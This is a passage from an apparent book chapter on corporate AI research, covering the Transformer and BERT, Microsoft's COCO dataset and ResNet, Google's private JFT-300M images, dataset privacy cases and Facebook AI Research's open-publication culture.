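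The usual score for translation is BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how much a program's wording overlaps with human translations. The table shows BLEU scores for English-to-German translation on a public benchmark and the total number of arithmetic operations used in training.

| System | BLEU | Operations in training |
|---|---|---|
| Google's recurrent network, 2016 | 24.6 | 23 × 10¹⁸ |
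| Facebook's convolutional network, May 2017 | 25.2 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| Several of Facebook's networks combined | 26.4 | 77 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, standard | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, large | 28.4 | 23 × 10¹⁸ |

The standard Transformer beat every earlier system, using about a third as much computation as Facebook's single network. The standard model took twelve hours to train on eight graphics processors, and the large model took three and a half days. The large model scored 41.8 on English-to-French translation, also a record for a single model. Stanford's *AI Index* later estimated that training the Transformer cost about $900.

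A university could have paid that, but the estimate leaves out the many failed designs that came before and the salaries of eight people with access to Google's hardware and its experience with translation. Google's advantage came more from the freedom to try many things quickly than from the size of any one experiment.

Google released the Transformer's code in a library called Tensor2Tensor, again under the Apache licence. The translation data was already public, so outsiders had what they needed to repeat the main experiments. Google applied for a patent in May 2017, about three weeks before the paper appeared, so publishing did not forfeit its right to one, and it received the patent in 2019.

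Rivals could still build on the work. The Apache licence gives users of the released code a right to the patents that the code needs. It doesn't cover code that others write themselves from the paper, but Google has not publicly sued anyone over the Transformer. The patent's main claim also describes a network with one half that reads a text and another that writes one. OpenAI's GPT models have only the writing half, so they may fall outside that claim, although Google has since patented other versions. Richard Socher, the head of the AI company You.com, said in an interview for *Publish or profit* (Hemmadi, 2024) that patents can help deter lawsuits from competitors. Google probably values its Transformer patents mainly for this purpose, since Microsoft, Facebook and others have large patent collections and could countersue if Google sued them.

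### BERT

OpenAI, then a small nonprofit laboratory, was among the first to build on the Transformer. In June 2018 it published GPT, a model it had trained to predict the next word in thousands of books and then adapted to particular tasks with a little further training. Earlier that year, a group at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington had published ELMo, which used recurrent networks to give each word a vector that depended on the sentence around it.

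Google's BERT followed in October 2018 and drew on both. A model trained to predict the next word can use only the words before it, so Jacob Devlin and three colleagues at Google trained BERT to predict words hidden in the middle of a text. In "she poured milk into her ___ and stirred it", the last three words make "coffee" a much better guess than "bowl". For every hidden word, the network gives each word in its vocabulary a probability, and the penalty is −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave the correct word. If the hidden word is "coffee" and training raises its probability from 0.2 to 0.6, the penalty falls from 1.61 to 0.51.

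Google trained BERT to predict 15 percent of the text in passages of up to 512 words or pieces of words. In a passage of that length, the training program picked about 77 pieces at random, replaced about 61 with a blank symbol, swapped about 8 for random words and left about 8 unchanged. The program used blanks for only some of them because ordinary text never contains the blank symbol, and a network trained only on blanks would have been less useful afterwards. Google also trained BERT to predict whether one passage followed another in the original text.

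Google trained two versions of BERT on 3.3 billion words from Wikipedia and a collection of unpublished books. The smaller had 110 million weights, about as many as GPT to allow a fair comparison, and the larger had 340 million. Each took four days to train, the smaller on 16 of Google's own TPU chips and the larger on 64.

The larger BERT model scored 80.5 on GLUE, a set of nine language tests, where GPT had scored 72.8. On SQuAD, a Stanford test in which a program finds the answer to a question in a passage, several BERT models together scored 93.2 and people scored 91.2. BERT was especially helpful where labelled examples were scarce. On one GLUE task with only 2,500 labelled examples, it was 70.1 percent accurate, compared with 56.0 percent for GPT.

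Google put the code and trained weights of both BERT models online within weeks, and soon added a version for about a hundred languages. It promised in its announcement that anyone could train a leading question-answering program in about 30 minutes on one of the TPUs it rented out, or in a few hours on a graphics processor. In the instructions, it warned that most of the larger model's results could not be reproduced on graphics cards with 12 to 16 gigabytes of memory, and recommended a rented TPU. BERT was free but most convenient to use on hardware Google rented out, which makes it the clearest example in Google's language research of a company giving away a complement to something it sells.

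### How academics came to depend on BERT

Before BERT, academics trained their own networks for each task, perhaps starting from word2vec's vectors. After its release, they downloaded BERT, added one small layer for the task and continued training for a few passes over their own data, a process called fine-tuning. The whole network already encoded some information about grammar and meaning, whereas word2vec had supplied only the bottom layer. An academic with one graphics card could get results close to the best in the world.

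In 2019, Emma Strubell and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst estimated that training even the smaller BERT model from scratch would cost about $3,800 to $12,600 in rented computing. A university could afford one such run, but hardly the dozens needed to find out which parts of a design matter. Facebook could afford them, and that year its researchers and colleagues at the University of Washington reported that Google had trained BERT far too little. Their improved version, RoBERTa, scored 88.5 on GLUE, and they published its weights too.

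Many academics studied the finished model instead. In *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), Anna Rogers, Olga Kovaleva and Anna Rumshisky reviewed over 150 studies of BERT less than two years after it appeared. Researchers had found that its middle layers hold the most information about grammar, that it handles numbers badly and often fails to account for the word "not", and that they could delete many of its attention units without making it worse. They had also found that training it to judge whether one passage followed another, as Google originally did, helped little or not at all. Google got a thorough inspection of its model for free. Academics could compare their results because they were studying the same model, but they had also put a great deal of effort into understanding one company's design choices.

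Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues (2023), in *Collaboration or Corporate Capture*, tried to measure how much language research had come to depend on companies. They drew 100 papers at random from the 2022 meeting of EMNLP, one of the main conferences on language processing, and recorded the models, datasets and earlier results that each relied on. Eighty-seven of the papers used at least one pretrained model, including 43 of the 50 whose authors all worked at universities or government institutes. Companies helped produce nearly all the pretrained models. More than half of the 2022 works that these papers relied on had a company author, compared with 13.3 percent of all papers in the field that year. Aitken and colleagues conclude that researchers cite company work at least three times as much as one would expect.

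The finding that almost everyone uses pretrained models is solid, but the threefold figure is weaker. Aitken and colleagues counted a cited work as industrial if even one author worked for any profit-making company. The 13.3 percent comes from a study that searched only for the 100 largest listed technology companies. This difference inflates the ratio. The average paper is also an odd baseline, because researchers rely on exceptional work, and a company with many computers will produce more of the models worth reusing. Aitken and colleagues say they have not proved that companies influence which questions the field studies.

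The 13.3 percent figure comes from *The Elephant in the Room* (Abdalla, Wahle and colleagues, 2023), which analyzed 78,187 language papers published since 1965. The share with an author from a large technology company rose from 1.5 percent in 1995 to only 5 percent in 2017, then to 14 percent in 2022. The steep rise began at about the time of the Transformer and BERT, though the study cannot establish how much they contributed to it. The list of companies may leave out private ones such as OpenAI, so the true share was probably higher.

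Abdalla and colleagues also looked up the careers of 681 authors from the 2022 ACL, the field's leading conference. Among professors with enough information online, 66 percent had received money from companies (72 percent in the United States and 38 percent in Europe). Google's parent company, Alphabet, had given the most grants. Of the students, 74 percent had held a company scholarship or internship. By then, nearly all language researchers had some connection with a company, through either money or models.

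### Was publishing the Transformer a mistake?

OpenAI used the Transformer to build the models behind ChatGPT, which launched in November 2022 and became the most serious challenge to Google's search engine in two decades. Many commentators have concluded that Google gave away one of the most valuable inventions of the century. All eight of the Transformer's inventors eventually left Google. Aidan Gomez co-founded Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, and Noam Shazeer co-founded Character.AI, which makes chatbots. In 2024 Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and bring Shazeer back.

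Publishing the Transformer was a mistake only if Google would have done better by keeping it secret, and secrecy would have been hard to maintain. Illia Polosukhin, one of the paper's eight authors, had already left Google by the time it appeared, and Gomez was a student visiting from the University of Toronto. California does not enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. Most of the ideas behind the design were also public. Attention had been developed in Montreal, and a month earlier Facebook had published a translation network that did not process text one word at a time. Somebody else would probably have found a similar design within a year or two, though this is a guess, and a two-year lead can be valuable.

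Google also had the Transformer longer than anyone. More than five years passed between the 2017 paper and ChatGPT, and by 2021 Google had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, which it did not open to the general public. Google worried about false and offensive answers and had a very profitable search business to protect, while OpenAI had less to lose. Much of the damage to Google that people blame on publishing the paper came from this later hesitation, which keeping the Transformer secret would not have prevented.

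Google benefited from publishing its language research because it could use the improvements outsiders made. OpenAI built GPT on Google's Transformer paper, and BERT, which Google released sixteen months after that paper, took from GPT the plan of pretraining a Transformer and then fine-tuning it. Google's PaLM model of 2022 used a way of marking word positions that researchers at a Chinese company, Zhuiyi, had published the year before. Google also benefited from using BERT in its search engine, where in October 2019 it began interpreting about one in ten English-language searches in the United States. Most of that benefit did not depend on publication, because Google could have used a secret Transformer just as well.

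The effect of publication on Google's staffing is harder to judge. Publication made the eight Transformer researchers famous, which helped them raise money for their own companies. But such researchers expected to publish, and Google might not have employed them in 2017 if it had forbidden publication. Nobody, including those who call publishing the paper a blunder, has convincingly quantified the effect.

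Google probably lost part of its lead by publishing the paper, though less than it lost by being slow to launch a chatbot. Publishing was still a sensible decision given what Google knew in 2017. The paper was mainly about translation, which Google offered to the public for free, and the researchers had no way of knowing that the same design would later answer questions people used to type into a search engine.

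Socher told Hemmadi that the major labs had all published constantly until ChatGPT, released in 2022, showed how much money there was in selling models. Google DeepMind, the company's merged AI laboratory, later restricted what its researchers could publish. Sara Hooker, who led Cohere's research arm in 2024, thought reduced sharing had hurt the field's progress on models that handle images as well as text. These models arrived after companies had begun to share less, and the free ones trailed their commercial counterparts by more than free language models did. Hooker advocated open research, and newer kinds of model may simply take longer to copy, but her comparison is some evidence that the earlier openness helped outsiders keep up.

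## Microsoft's image research: COCO, ResNet and the datasets companies kept, 2014–2019

word2vec and BERT could learn from plain text, but in the mid-2010s most image networks still needed pictures that people had labelled. Universities had supplied the main collection, ImageNet. Microsoft then made two contributions that almost everyone in the field came to use. In 2014 it paid for COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, and in 2015 its Beijing laboratory published ResNet, a way of training much deeper networks. Google had a private collection about 250 times as large as the usual ImageNet training set. It published what it learned from those pictures but not the pictures themselves.

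### COCO

In the ImageNet contest, programs mainly had to name the object in a picture. In object detection, a program has to draw a box around every object and name each one. The standard benchmark, PASCAL VOC, covered 20 kinds of object in about 11,000 pictures, and its organisers ran their last contest in 2012.

In *Microsoft COCO*, Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014) set out to build a larger and harder dataset. A web search for "bike" mostly returns side views of a single bicycle. Programs worked well on such pictures but badly on a bicycle half hidden behind a parked car. The team therefore searched the photo site Flickr for pairs such as "dog + car", which returned cluttered scenes that usually contained other objects too. To decide which kinds of object to include, they combined existing lists with the names children aged four to eight gave to things around them, then voted on 272 candidates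 and chose 91.

Six of the ten authors worked at universities or academic institutes, two at Microsoft and two at Facebook, one of whom had done most of his share while at Microsoft. Microsoft paid for all the labelling, which people did through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that offers small paid tasks. The work had four steps:

1. Eight people looked at each picture and dragged an icon onto one example of every kind of object they saw. One vote out of eight was enough, because later steps could remove a mistake but not recover a missed object. This took about 20,000 hours.
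2. Eight people marked the other examples of each kind, up to ten per person, in another 10,000 hours or so.
3. One person traced the outline of each object. A thousand outlines took more than 22 hours, and only about a third of the applicants passed the training test.
4. Between three and five others judged each outline, and the team sent the bad ones back for someone to redo.

Lin and colleagues put the total labelling time at over 70,000 hours, about 35 years of full-time work for one person, and counted 2.5 million labelled objects in 328,000 pictures. For the smaller public version of COCO, *Semantic Segmentation based Scene Understanding in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) lists 1.5 million objects of 80 kinds and just over 200,000 labelled pictures. The organisers kept the test pictures' labels secret so that nobody could train on them.

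COCO's images were much harder than those in the older PASCAL dataset. They contained 7.7 objects on average, compared with 2.3 in PASCAL, and a detector trained on PASCAL scored 29.6 on that dataset but 16.9 on COCO.

COCO did not strictly need a company, since academics had also built ImageNet through Amazon Mechanical Turk. But at an assumed five dollars an hour, its 70,000 hours of labeling would cost $350,000, which few university groups could spend on a single dataset. Microsoft released the labels for free, and the benchmark carried its name.

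### How the score works

A detector's box rarely matches the true one exactly, so the scorer measures their overlap:

overlap = area inside both boxes / area inside at least one of them

Suppose the true box is 100 pixels wide and 100 high, and the detector draws one of the same size 20 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 80 × 100 = 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so the overlap is 0.67. PASCAL counted a box as correct if its overlap was at least 0.5.

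The detector also gives each box a confidence value, and the scorer goes through the boxes from highest confidence to lowest. In this invented example, the test pictures contain four dogs and the detector has drawn five boxes.

| Box | Correct? | Dogs found so far | Share of boxes correct so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 1 of 4 | 1.00 |
| 2 | yes | 2 of 4 | 1.00 |
| 3 | no | 2 of 4 | 0.67 |
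| 4 | yes | 3 of 4 | 0.75 |
| 5 | no | 3 of 4 | 0.60 |

Average precision is roughly the mean of the last column's values for the four dogs, taken when the detector finds each one, with zero for the dog it missed: (1.00 + 1.00 + 0.75 + 0) / 4 = 0.69. If the detector had given its third box a lower confidence than its fourth, the score would have been 0.75. A detector therefore scores higher by finding more objects and by ranking its correct boxes above its wrong ones.

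COCO's main score averages this number over all 80 kinds of object and over ten versions of the overlap rule, from 0.5 to 0.95. The box in the example above, with an overlap of 0.67, would count as correct under PASCAL's rule but under only four of COCO's ten. Researchers who wanted a high score now had to place their boxes precisely.

From 2015 COCO's organisers held a yearly contest. Microsoft won the first with a score of 37.4 out of 100, and the Chinese company Megvii won in 2017 with 52.5. Outside the contest, reviewers came to expect a COCO score in any paper on detection, which gave researchers a strong reason to work on whatever raised the score. Researchers still use COCO, and *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Kalfaoglu, 2026) reports scores of 40.9 to 57.5 for a family of fast detectors released twelve years after the dataset.

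### Why deeper networks trained worse

AlexNet had eight layers, and by 2014 the best ImageNet networks had about twenty. Adding layers had improved results so far, but beyond a certain depth it made them worse. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (Kaiming He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) compared networks of 18 and 34 layers, with and without a small design change. The table gives the percentage of ImageNet pictures for which each network's first guess was wrong.

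| Layers | Plain network | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 27.94 | 27.88 |
| 34 | 28.54 | 25.03 |

The plain 34-layer network also did worse than the 18-layer one on the pictures they had trained on. This rules out the usual explanation, overfitting, in which a network memorises its training pictures and then fails on new ones. The result is also odd, because a 34-layer network could match an 18-layer one by copying its layers and having the other 16 pass their input along unchanged. The training procedure was not finding this solution, or any other as good.

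The Microsoft team made it easy to find. In a ResNet, each block of two or three layers adds its input to its own output:

y = F(x) + x

Here x is the list of numbers entering the block, F(x) is what its layers calculate and y is what the block passes on. Suppose x is (2.0, 1.0, 0.5) and the ideal output is (2.1, 1.0, 0.4). The layers in a plain block have to produce all three output numbers, while those in a ResNet block only have to produce the difference, (0.1, 0.0, −0.1), which is called the residual. If the block should leave x unchanged, training only has to push the ResNet block's weights towards zero, whereas weights of zero in a plain block would wipe out the signal. Adding x to F(x) needs no extra weights and almost no extra calculation.

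This explanation assumes that most blocks in a deep network need to make only small changes to their input. Kaiming He and colleagues checked this by measuring each layer's output in trained networks. The outputs were generally smaller in ResNets than in plain networks, and smaller still in deeper ResNets.

The reason plain networks fail is less clear. Bela's *AI paper by 4 Chinese paved way for ChatGPT, AlphaGo* gives the common explanation that the learning signal weakens as it passes through more layers. ResNet's inventors thought this unlikely. Their plain networks used batch normalisation, a technique which Google had published earlier that year and which keeps signals at a sensible strength, and they checked that the training corrections were not fading as they passed back through the layers. Training for three times as long did not help. They suspected that deep plain networks learn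 extremely slowly, but left the question open.

A few months before ResNet, Rupesh Srivastava and colleagues in Switzerland had published highway networks, which already used shortcuts between layers. Those shortcuts had adjustable gates that could close. ResNet's shortcut is simpler and always open, and Microsoft's researchers showed that networks using it kept getting more accurate at depths where nobody had yet reported gains.

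### ResNet's results and its spread

Microsoft's entry to the 2015 ImageNet contest combined six ResNets of up to 152 layers. The correct label was not among its top five predictions for 3.57 percent of the pictures, compared with 6.66 percent for Google's winning entry the year before. The 152-layer network needed less computation than VGG, a 19-layer network from the University of Oxford. When the team replaced VGG with a 101-layer ResNet in an otherwise identical object detector, the detector's score on COCO rose from 21.2 to 27.2. With further refinements, the team won COCO's contests for detecting and outlining objects, as well as three ImageNet contests.

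Adding more layers did not always help. On a small dataset of 50,000 tiny pictures, a network with 1,202 layers classified its training pictures almost perfectly but made more errors on new ones than a network with 110 layers, probably because it overfit.

Microsoft's researchers put the trained weights of their 50-, 101- and 152-layer networks online. A group that wanted to find tumours in scans or count cars in satellite photographs could start from these weights and fine-tune them on its own pictures, much as language researchers later did with BERT. Google's researchers used the weights as a benchmark for their own version of the 101-layer network, which they found was about one percentage point more accurate. Google also put the same kind of shortcut around the layers of the Transformer in 2017.

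The ResNet paper has become one of the most cited in any science. Bela reports that a *Nature* analysis in April 2025 ranked it first among papers published since 2000, with between 103,756 and 254,074 citations depending on the database. Microsoft Research (2026) put the figure at over 320,000 when the paper won the Longuet-Higgins Prize, which honours papers from the same conference ten years earlier (IEEE Computer Society, 2026). Many of these citations come from work that only used a ResNet as a standard part, so the count is a better measure of how widely the design spread than of how much readers learned from it.

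Company papers on computer vision were cited more often, on average, than academic ones. In *Industry and Academic Research in Computer Vision*, Kotseruba, Papagelis and Tsotsos (2021) studied 14,686 papers from the field's leading conferences between 2010 and 2019. Their totals imply an average of about 23 citations for papers written only by company authors, 12 for joint papers and 10 for purely academic ones. Only 548 papers came from companies alone, so a few famous ones such as ResNet may have raised the company average.

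Microsoft's own gain is harder to judge. It got publicity from winning, and anyone could now improve a design its engineers understood well. But Kaiming He left for Facebook in 2016, and two of his three ResNet co-authors, Jian Sun and Xiangyu Zhang, went to Megvii, where they worked on the detector that won the 2017 COCO contest.

### Baidu and the ImageNet rules

Contest results were good advertising, and at least one company's team broke the rules to get them. *Deep Image* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, January 2015) described an image recogniser that Baidu, the Chinese search company, had trained on a supercomputer it built for deep learning. In May Baidu announced an ImageNet error of 4.58 percent, slightly lower than Google's 4.82 and Microsoft's 4.94.

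ImageNet's organisers let each team test its program against the hidden answers twice a week. In June they announced that Baidu's team had used about 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions in six months. They barred the company from the contest for a year, and Baidu apologised and withdrew the result.

The limit matters because a team that tries often enough will eventually get a lucky score. Suppose a team has 200 programs that each get exactly 4.8 percent of all pictures wrong. On a test of 100,000 pictures, chance would typically move each score by about 0.07 percentage points. If the programs made their mistakes independently, the best of the 200 would score about 4.6 percent, an improvement equal to most of Baidu's lead over Google. Real variants of one system make many of the same mistakes, so luck would help them less. However, a team can also use each score to decide which changes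 to keep, and gradually fit its program to the test.

### The pictures Google kept

In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (2017), Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues pointed out that networks and processors had grown enormously since 2012, while researchers still trained on the same million or so ImageNet pictures. To test the effect of more data, they used JFT-300M, an internal Google collection of 300 million pictures closely related to the data behind the company's image search.

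An algorithm, rather than people, had labelled these pictures. It started with more than a billion possible pairs of picture and label, and selected from them using the text of web pages, the links between pages and the behaviour of users. It kept 375 million labels in 18,291 categories, and about a fifth of those labels were wrong. For example, some pictures of tortoiseshell glasses were labelled "tortoise".

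Sun and colleagues trained a 101-layer ResNet on the collection for two months, using 50 graphics processors, and then fine-tuned it on public benchmarks. It scored 37.4 on COCO, compared with 34.3 for the same network trained only on ImageNet, and equalled Microsoft's winning combination of three networks from 2015. On ImageNet, the share of correct first guesses rose from 77.5 to 79.2 percent. Scores rose with the logarithm of the number of pictures, so going from 30 million to 300 million added about as much as going from 3 million to 30 million. Larger networks benefited more from the extra data, which raised the COCO score of a 152-layer network by about 3 points and that of a 50-layer network by 1.9.

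Outsiders could read about this work but could not repeat it, which mattered because the evidence conflicted. Researchers at Facebook had earlier trained on 100 million public Flickr pictures and found that detection stopped improving. Sun and colleagues suggested that the older study had used networks that were too small, and that Flickr's pictures were less varied and their labels noisier. Outsiders could test the first explanation by training a larger network on the Flickr pictures, but they needed JFT-300M to test the second. Two of the four researchers also worked at Carnegie Mellon University, so some academics could use the collection, but only by working for Google as well.

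Sun and colleagues hoped their results would inspire "collective efforts in building larger datasets", but did not explain why Google had not released its own. Google had good reasons not to, since it did not own most of the pictures, many presumably showed private people, and the labels drew on the behaviour of its search engine's users. The dataset also gave Google an advantage that rivals could not copy from a paper, which fits Hartmann and Henkel's argument about data as a complement. Facebook, too, published results from Instagram pictures that it did not release. Anyone could view the pictures in the app, but *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021) notes that researchers could not collect them for their own experiments.

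A public substitute eventually came from LAION, a small German non-profit. In 2022 it published LAION-5B, a list of links to more than five billion pictures on the web, with the text that accompanied them. Distributing links instead of pictures avoided part of the copyright problem, and the image generator Stable Diffusion was trained on the collection. It was too large for anyone to look through, and in December 2023 researchers at Stanford found links in it to images of child sexual abuse. LAION took the list down until it had removed those links.

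### What a release can cost

A company that publishes a method mainly risks helping its competitors, but publishing data about people can also harm those people, and the company may not find out until years later.

Netflix learned this before deep learning became popular. In 2006 it offered a million dollars to anyone who could improve its predictions of subscribers' film ratings by 10 percent, and released about 100 million past ratings with the subscribers' names removed. *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) showed that subscribers could still be identified from the films they had rated.

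A few ratings of obscure films can be enough to identify someone. Suppose three films have each been rated by one subscriber in a thousand. If people chose films independently, the chance that a given subscriber had rated all three would be one in a billion, and the Netflix data covered only about 500,000 people. Tastes do overlap, but anyone who fits all three is still probably the person you are looking for. Narayanan and Shmatikov matched the Netflix records against ratings that people had posted publicly under their own names on the Internet Movie Database. They identified the records of a couple of known users, which was enough to demonstrate that the attack worked. Those records included films the users had not rated publicly, which revealed their apparent political views.

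Netflix paid the prize in 2009 and planned a second contest with more personal data, but cancelled it in 2010 after a lawsuit and questions from the US Federal Trade Commission. Researchers on recommendation systems had gained a great deal from the first dataset, but Netflix did not release another like it.

Microsoft had a similar experience with faces. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2016) published *MS-Celeb-1M*, a dataset of about 10 million pictures of faces collected from the web, which they believed to be the largest public dataset of its kind. They wanted programs to recognise a million celebrities, and suggested uses such as captioning photographs and analysing news videos. The artist and researcher Adam Harvey later found that the "celebrities" included journalists and activists, some of them critics of surveillance, and that companies selling face recognition to the police in China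 had used the pictures. Microsoft withdrew the dataset in 2019, telling the *Financial Times* that the site had been meant for academic use and that the employee who ran it had left.

A publisher that withdraws a dataset cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded. *Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2020) describes a dataset that its owners removed in June 2019 after similar reporting. Other people still offered it for download, and scientists kept using it in papers. COCO also contains images of hundreds of thousands of people who never agreed to take part, but they are labelled only as "person", which is probably why it has caused much less trouble.

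### Who supplies the common datasets

*Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) measured how much the field relies on datasets from a few institutions. It used records from Papers With Code, a website run by Facebook's researchers that lists which datasets each paper uses. In a sample of 26,535 papers, datasets from twelve institutions, including both universities and companies, accounted for more than half of the 43,140 recorded uses.

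A few datasets also dominated within each research topic. Koch and colleagues measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if researchers use all datasets equally and 1 if they use only one. The median across topics in 2020 was 0.60, the same as for five datasets used 17, 2, 2, 2 and 2 times. Adjusted for each topic's size and age, the coefficient had risen by about 0.11 since 2015. Researchers often borrowed a well-known dataset from another topic even when they had one made for their own. Only about 7 percent of papers on generating images tested their programs on datasets made for image generation.

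Some concentration on a few datasets is useful, because two detectors are easy to compare if both have a COCO score, and a rich institution can spare everyone else the cost of labelling. But concentration also gives the institutions that supply the datasets some influence over what the field studies. In face recognition, companies, the US military or the Chinese government had paid for four of the eight main datasets, and those four accounted for about a third of all uses.

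The figure of twelve institutions probably understates how many people were involved, because Koch and colleagues credited each dataset to the employer of its paper's last author. Under that rule, COCO is credited to one institution, although its authors came from seven.

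## Facebook AI Research: a company lab run on academic terms, from 2013

Yann LeCun founded Facebook AI Research (FAIR) in December 2013 and directed it while also working as a professor at New York University. Kaiming He joined from Microsoft in 2016. For about a decade, the lab's researchers worked much as they would have at a university, choosing many of their own projects, publishing the results and giving away most of their code. Facebook renamed itself Meta in 2021, and the lab has since lost much of its independence and many of its best-known researchers.

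### How Facebook hired LeCun

Shortly after he took the job, LeCun told the NYU Center for Data Science how Facebook had recruited him. At first the company wanted only advice about deep learning from him and Yoshua Bengio. Mike Schroepfer, its chief technology officer, then asked whether LeCun would like to join. LeCun replied that he was happy at NYU and did not want to leave New York, and he suggested other people. He told Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, the same thing by phone. When the two met in California, LeCun learned that Zuckerberg wanted a research lab with very ambitious goals and would let him run it from New York while he kept his professorship part-time.

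Facebook put the New York branch of the lab at 770 Broadway, just up the street from NYU. LeCun stepped down as director of the university's Center for Data Science but continued to teach and kept his students. He expected his NYU group to concentrate more on principles and less on applications. He said New York had plenty of people with industrial research experience and would attract Europeans unwilling to move to California. According to Fortune (2025), he was still an NYU professor when he decided to leave Meta twelve years later.

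LeCun did not mention open publication in the NYU interview. The best-known account of his plans for it is in TNW's *How Facebook’s Yann LeCun is charting a path to human-level artificial intelligence* (2020). He recalled having "somewhat of a carte blanche" to organise the lab, and TNW reported that he immediately made open research its basis. By then FAIR was famous for its openness, so he may have remembered the plan as clearer than it had been. But he clearly cared about open publication before he joined Facebook. Seven months earlier, he and Bengio had chaired the first ICLR, and had asked authors to put their papers online before submitting them.

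### Working at FAIR

LeCun argued for publishing mainly because it helped him hire. Scientists care about their influence on other scientists, he told TNW, so the best of them would turn down a company that forbade them to talk about their work. He did not worry much about rivals copying FAIR's methods, because few could deploy them to as many users as Facebook could, and because a lead over Google was "never more than a few months". In 2014, for example, FAIR's researchers posted a paper on memory networks, which store facts and look them up to answer questions. Three days later, DeepMind, the London lab that Google had bought that year, posted a paper on a very similar idea.

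He also argued that Facebook lacked much of the science it needed for the products it wanted to build, so it gained from anything that sped up the whole field. This argument is persuasive for a company that makes its money from advertising. Facebook offered translation to its users for free, so a rival that copied FAIR's translation network took no customers from it.

FAIR recruited professors part-time, took students as interns and gave money to universities. It opened its first European lab in Paris in 2015. It had first considered London, but LeCun recalled that London was difficult because DeepMind was already there, whereas he saw no comparable AI lab on the continent. In Paris, FAIR used a French scheme under which a company employs a doctoral student whom a university supervises. One of these students, Guillaume Lample, later helped create Meta's Llama language models and then co-founded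 a competitor, Mistral AI.

*Meta's AI research lab is 'dying a slow death,' some insiders say* (Goldman, 2025) quotes several people who worked at FAIR in these years. William Falcon, who did some of his doctoral research there in 2019, said that people could do what a professor does, but with a lot more computing power and money. Another former researcher recalled that anyone could propose a project in robotics or speech recognition to their manager and just do it. Former employees who dislike what a lab has become may remember its past too fondly, but the variety of FAIR's publications supports these accounts.

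### What FAIR released and what it kept

In a 2018 account of the lab's first five years, Facebook wrote that FAIR's teams published "early and often" and released code, datasets and tools "where possible". In practice, whether they released these depended largely on whose data a project used.

Facebook had a small team working on pictures of people before FAIR existed. In 2014 that team and Lior Wolf of Tel Aviv University published DeepFace, a network that decides whether two photographs show the same person. It uses a rough 3D model of a face to turn each head towards the camera, then reduces each face to a list of numbers and compares the two lists. On a public benchmark of 6,000 pairs of photographs, DeepFace was right 97.35 percent of the time, compared with 97.53 percent for people.

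The researchers had trained DeepFace on 4.4 million labelled photographs of 4,030 Facebook users. Facebook published neither the trained weights nor the photographs, which it could hardly have released because the people in them had shared them for other purposes. The paper explained the method in detail, but outsiders needed another source of faces to repeat it. At Oxford, Omkar Parkhi and two colleagues collected 2.6 million photographs of 2,622 celebrities from the web. In 2015 they reported 98.95 percent accuracy on the same benchmark and put their trained weights online. Facebook's secrecy about the data therefore delayed academics by about a year.

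FAIR could be far more open with fastText, a program it released in 2016 for sorting texts and making word vectors. word2vec had no vector for a word missing from its training text. Tomas Mikolov, who had moved from Google to Facebook, and his colleagues solved this by giving vectors to pieces of words and adding those vectors together. Suppose the training text contains "cook", "baker" and "smoke" but not "cooker". The three-letter pieces of "cooker" are "coo", "ook", "oke" and "ker". The program has learned the first two from "cook", the third from "smoke" and the last from "baker", so it can produce a reasonable vector for "cooker". The real program also uses longer pieces and marks the beginnings and ends of words.

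fastText's use of parts of words helps most in languages such as Finnish or Turkish, where one word can take hundreds of forms and even a large collection of text will miss many of them. FAIR published the code, along with ready-made word vectors for 157 languages trained on Wikipedia and other public web pages. Facebook reported that fastText cut some training jobs from days with earlier methods to seconds. Researchers could now classify texts on an ordinary computer, even in languages of no commercial interest to companies.

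Four FAIR researchers, including Kaiming He and two of COCO's creators, published Mask R-CNN in 2017. It draws a box around each object in a picture, then finds the object's outline by deciding which points in a small grid over the box belong to the object. A good outline depends on precise positions, which earlier detectors rounded. A network shrinks a picture as it processes it, so one cell of its internal grid may span 16 pixels. An edge at pixel 200 then lies at 200 / 16 = 12.5 cells. Rounding to 12 or 13 moves the edge by 8 pixels, enough to miss a distant pedestrian's arm. Mask R-CNN keeps the 12.5 and averages the values of the two nearest cells. In one comparison, this change alone raised the COCO score for outlines by about three points.

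The complete system scored 35.7 for outlines, compared with 33.6 for the winner of the 2016 COCO contest. FAIR had used only public pictures, so it had no privacy reason to hold anything back, but it took ten months to release the code. By then outsiders had written their own versions from the paper, including a popular one by Matterport, a company that makes 3D scans of buildings. FAIR's release, called Detectron, also included trained weights for dozens of variants, which saved other groups weeks of computing and gave them a reliable standard for comparison.

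Facebook sometimes published a model's weights when it could not publish the data behind them. In 2018 it trained image-recognition models on up to 3.5 billion public Instagram pictures, using 17,000 hashtags as labels, and reached 85.4 percent accuracy on ImageNet. It did not release the pictures, but a year later it released trained weights for non-commercial use. Academics could build on the models but could not check how the data had shaped them.

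### The dispute over dual posts

Facebook made LeCun's arrangement a recruitment policy, hiring other professors who kept their university posts. In 2018 these included Luke Zettlemoyer of the University of Washington, and Abhinav Gupta and Jessica Hodgins of Carnegie Mellon. Critics warned of a "brain drain". LeCun told GeekWire that Facebook took only one or two people from each university, to avoid disrupting their departments, and was not too possessive about inventions. It was also giving the universities millions of dollars and planned to support doctoral students. He added that Facebook never used its patents to stop others from using its technology, which made it easier to collaborate.

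That August, Ben Recht, David Forsyth and Alexei Efros, professors at Berkeley and the University of Illinois, published *You Cannot Serve Two Masters*, a reply to the idea that professors could divide their time between a company and a university. They objected particularly to professors giving the company 80 percent of their time, which leaves one day a week for lectures, doctoral students and all other department work. Such a professor also has two employers with different interests. A few months later, Ariel Procaccia, then at Carnegie Mellon, argued that companies were also harming themselves by hiring the people who would have trained their future employees.

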